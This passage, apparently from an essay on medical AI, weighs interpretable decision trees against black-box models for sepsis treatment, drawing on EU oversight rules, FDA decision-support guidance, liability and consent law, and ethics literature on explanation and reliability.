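Doctors also need grounds for using these powers. Article 14 requires that overseers can understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Its reference to "the interpretation tools and methods available" leaves room for post-hoc explanations. But explanations that marked areas on images did not protect clinicians from a biased model, whereas most doctors in a simulated ward stopped extreme doses after examining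 the patient themselves. Doctors with a stop button and a screen of explanations could still miss less obvious errors.

Under American law, some decision-support software can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it is meant to let doctors check the reasons for its advice. Congress created this exemption in 2016. The software must be intended to let professionals "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on them. Software that fails the conditions is still legal, but, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a device.

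The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes the purpose of the agency's current guidance on these conditions. The full text, issued on 29 January and transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and supply relevant information about the individual patient. The description may state that the software uses machine learning, so the condition doesn't rule out neural networks in principle.

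One example in the guidance is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails because doctors get too little information about its inputs, the independence of the validation data, and the variables that most influenced a recommendation. The developer could disclose the first two without changing the algorithm, and a post-hoc ranking might identify the influential variables. But the guidance also says that doctors benefit from understanding how the logic was applied to the patient, which a decision tree would show directly.

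An interpretable policy for sepsis treatment would also fail this condition. The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet it, because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. A decision tree with two questions would therefore fail, even though a doctor could work through it in seconds. The guidance lists a sepsis alarm as an example of a device. Software that prescribed one specific dose would usually fail another condition, and so would software that analysed a continuous stream of blood-pressure readings.

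The developer of a sepsis policy therefore has to satisfy the FDA, whose assessment replaces the doctor's own review of the basis for the policy's recommendations. That is reasonable if trials support the policy. If the agency has only estimates from old records, hidden confounding can bias its assessment just as it can anyone else's.

### Contesting a decision

To contest a decision, people need something specific to object to. The credit customer might find that her file contains another person's debt, or she might accept the data and call the rule unfair. The company can easily correct the file and run the policy again, even if the policy is a black box, but she can't object to the rule unless she knows what it is.

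An expert could learn a lot by running the network on different data, but the company may claim that the information needed is a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that the company must then give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. An authority could examine a black box on the customer's behalf, but this might be expensive, whereas a customer who can read the rule can object without hiring anyone. If an expert spent 20 hours at €150 an hour, the €3,000 bill would equal 25 years of payments on the phone contract.

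A patient in septic shock can rarely contest a dose before receiving it. If she sues afterwards, the court will usually ask whether the doctor provided competent care, not how the software arrived at its advice. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) argued that current law therefore encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm standard treatment. A doctor who followed an unusual recommendation and harmed the patient could be held liable. Such recommendations are also where a learned policy could improve on existing practice, so patients may miss some of its benefit if doctors fear liability. An interpretable rule would at least help a doctor argue that departing from the standard was reasonable.

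### Whether reliability is enough

Even where the law may allow a hospital to use a black box, whether it should is a separate ethical question. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors often rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Plausible theories have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that insisting on explainable systems could deprive patients of more accurate ones.

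The comparison with aspirin is imperfect because doctors knew the rule for giving aspirin, even though they didn't know how it worked. With a black-box vasopressor policy, pharmacologists know how noradrenaline raises blood pressure, but nobody can follow the rule for giving it. A trial of a policy with 750 states also tests hundreds of rules together, while a trial of aspirin tests one simple rule. London's argument depends on the testing, so it doesn't support a policy that researchers have tested only on old records.

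In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that doctors are justified in believing an algorithm's results if it is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability includes verification and validation, robustness, expert knowledge and a history of successful use. Deep networks trained on sepsis records do badly by this standard because they have no history of successful use and changing only the random seed can alter their recommendations. Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief doesn't settle what a doctor should do, since a patient may not want a treatment even if an algorithm reliably predicts that it will prolong life.

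In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that explanations can justify trust in individual decisions. A heat map on a chest X-ray may mark the right part of the lung without showing what the model found there, and doctors then fill the gap with their own assumptions. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation instead, though they think explanations can help developers and auditors find faults. They mainly criticize post-hoc explanations, so much of their argument doesn't apply to a small decision tree.

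*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability on the ground that patients benefit from a system only through what doctors and patients do with its output. If doctors prefer an interpretable system and use it more, it may do more good than a more accurate black box. Suppose survival is 75% without either system, 80% if doctors always follow a black box, and 79% if they always follow a small decision tree. If doctors follow the black box for 40% of patients and the tree for 80%, and the benefit is the same for everyone, survival is 77% with the black box and 78.2% with the tree. For the black box to give higher survival than the tree at that rate of use, doctors would have to follow it for more than 64% of patients.

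This argument depends on how doctors behave. In experiments, post-hoc explanations didn't make doctors follow sepsis advice noticeably more often, but none of those experiments gave doctors a small decision tree. The insulin trial suggests that doctors will sometimes follow a black box readily.

### Consent and patients' values

Some objections to black boxes appeal to informed consent, the principle that patients should learn what matters to a treatment decision before agreeing to it. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. But a doctor can explain the risks of a vasopressor without knowing how software chose it. Many patients in septic shock are also too ill to consent, so doctors must act in their best interests.

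Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* that black boxes make it harder for doctors and patients to decide on treatment together. Doctors who don't know why a system recommends a treatment can't help patients weigh the reasons for and against it. McDougall (2019), in *Computer Knows Best?*, is concerned about the values that designers build into a system. A system that ranks cancer treatments by how long patients live imposes that priority on patients who care more about quality of life. McDougall wants systems that let each patient's values influence the ranking.

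An interpretable policy doesn't solve this problem by itself. In the earlier example, treatment A saved more lives and treatment B spared more patients dialysis. A decision tree trained on survival alone will recommend A. A patient who reads the tree won't learn that B would be better for someone who badly wants to avoid dialysis. For that, she needs to know which outcomes the reward includes. Developers could also make the weight on dialysis an input and train a neural network to recommend the best treatment for any weight. The network would be harder to read than the tree, but its recommendation could reflect her wishes if her doctor could express them as a number.

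### Why was the vasopressor started?

A woman who has recovered from septic shock asks why she was given a vasopressor on her first night in hospital. At the time, her mean arterial pressure was 61 mmHg, her lactate was 4.2 mmol/L, and her chart recorded 2.5 litres of fluid given.

If the hospital used a small decision tree, the answer might be that it starts a vasopressor when blood pressure is below 65 and the patient has already had at least two litres of fluid. The patient can check this against her records. If the chart included a litre she never received, she could object that the tree should have recommended more fluid instead. But the tree doesn't explain why the threshold is two litres. If hidden confounding produced that number, the rule is bad even though the explanation describes it accurately.

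If the hospital used a neural network, a post-hoc ranking might list pressure, lactate and earlier fluid as the most influential readings. The ranking wouldn't show the patient whether the earlier fluid counted for or against the drug. A search might also show that the network would not have recommended the drug at a pressure of 68. This is true of the network but easy to misunderstand, because it describes how the recommendation would have changed with a different reading, while she may want to know what would have happened to her without the drug.

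She could learn something about that from a trial. Suppose that 40% of patients died under usual care and 35% under the policy, and that the policy harmed nobody. Out of 100 patients treated under the policy, 60 would have survived anyway and five survived because of it. Since she is one of the 65 survivors, the chance that the policy saved her life is 5 in 65, or about one in 13. But the trial compared whole courses of treatment, so it can't show whether the vasopressor on the first night made the difference.

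Her doctor would probably just say that her blood pressure was still dangerously low after a lot of fluid, and that the drug raises it. That is a good answer if the doctor would have started the drug anyway, but it is misleading if the doctor had planned to give more fluid and changed course because of the software. If the software used a decision tree, the doctor could name the rule and defend it on medical grounds, but for a neural network the doctor would need a trial in which patients did better under the policy. Without such a trial, a post-hoc explanation could show the patient which inputs led to the network's recommendation, but not why her doctor was right to follow it.
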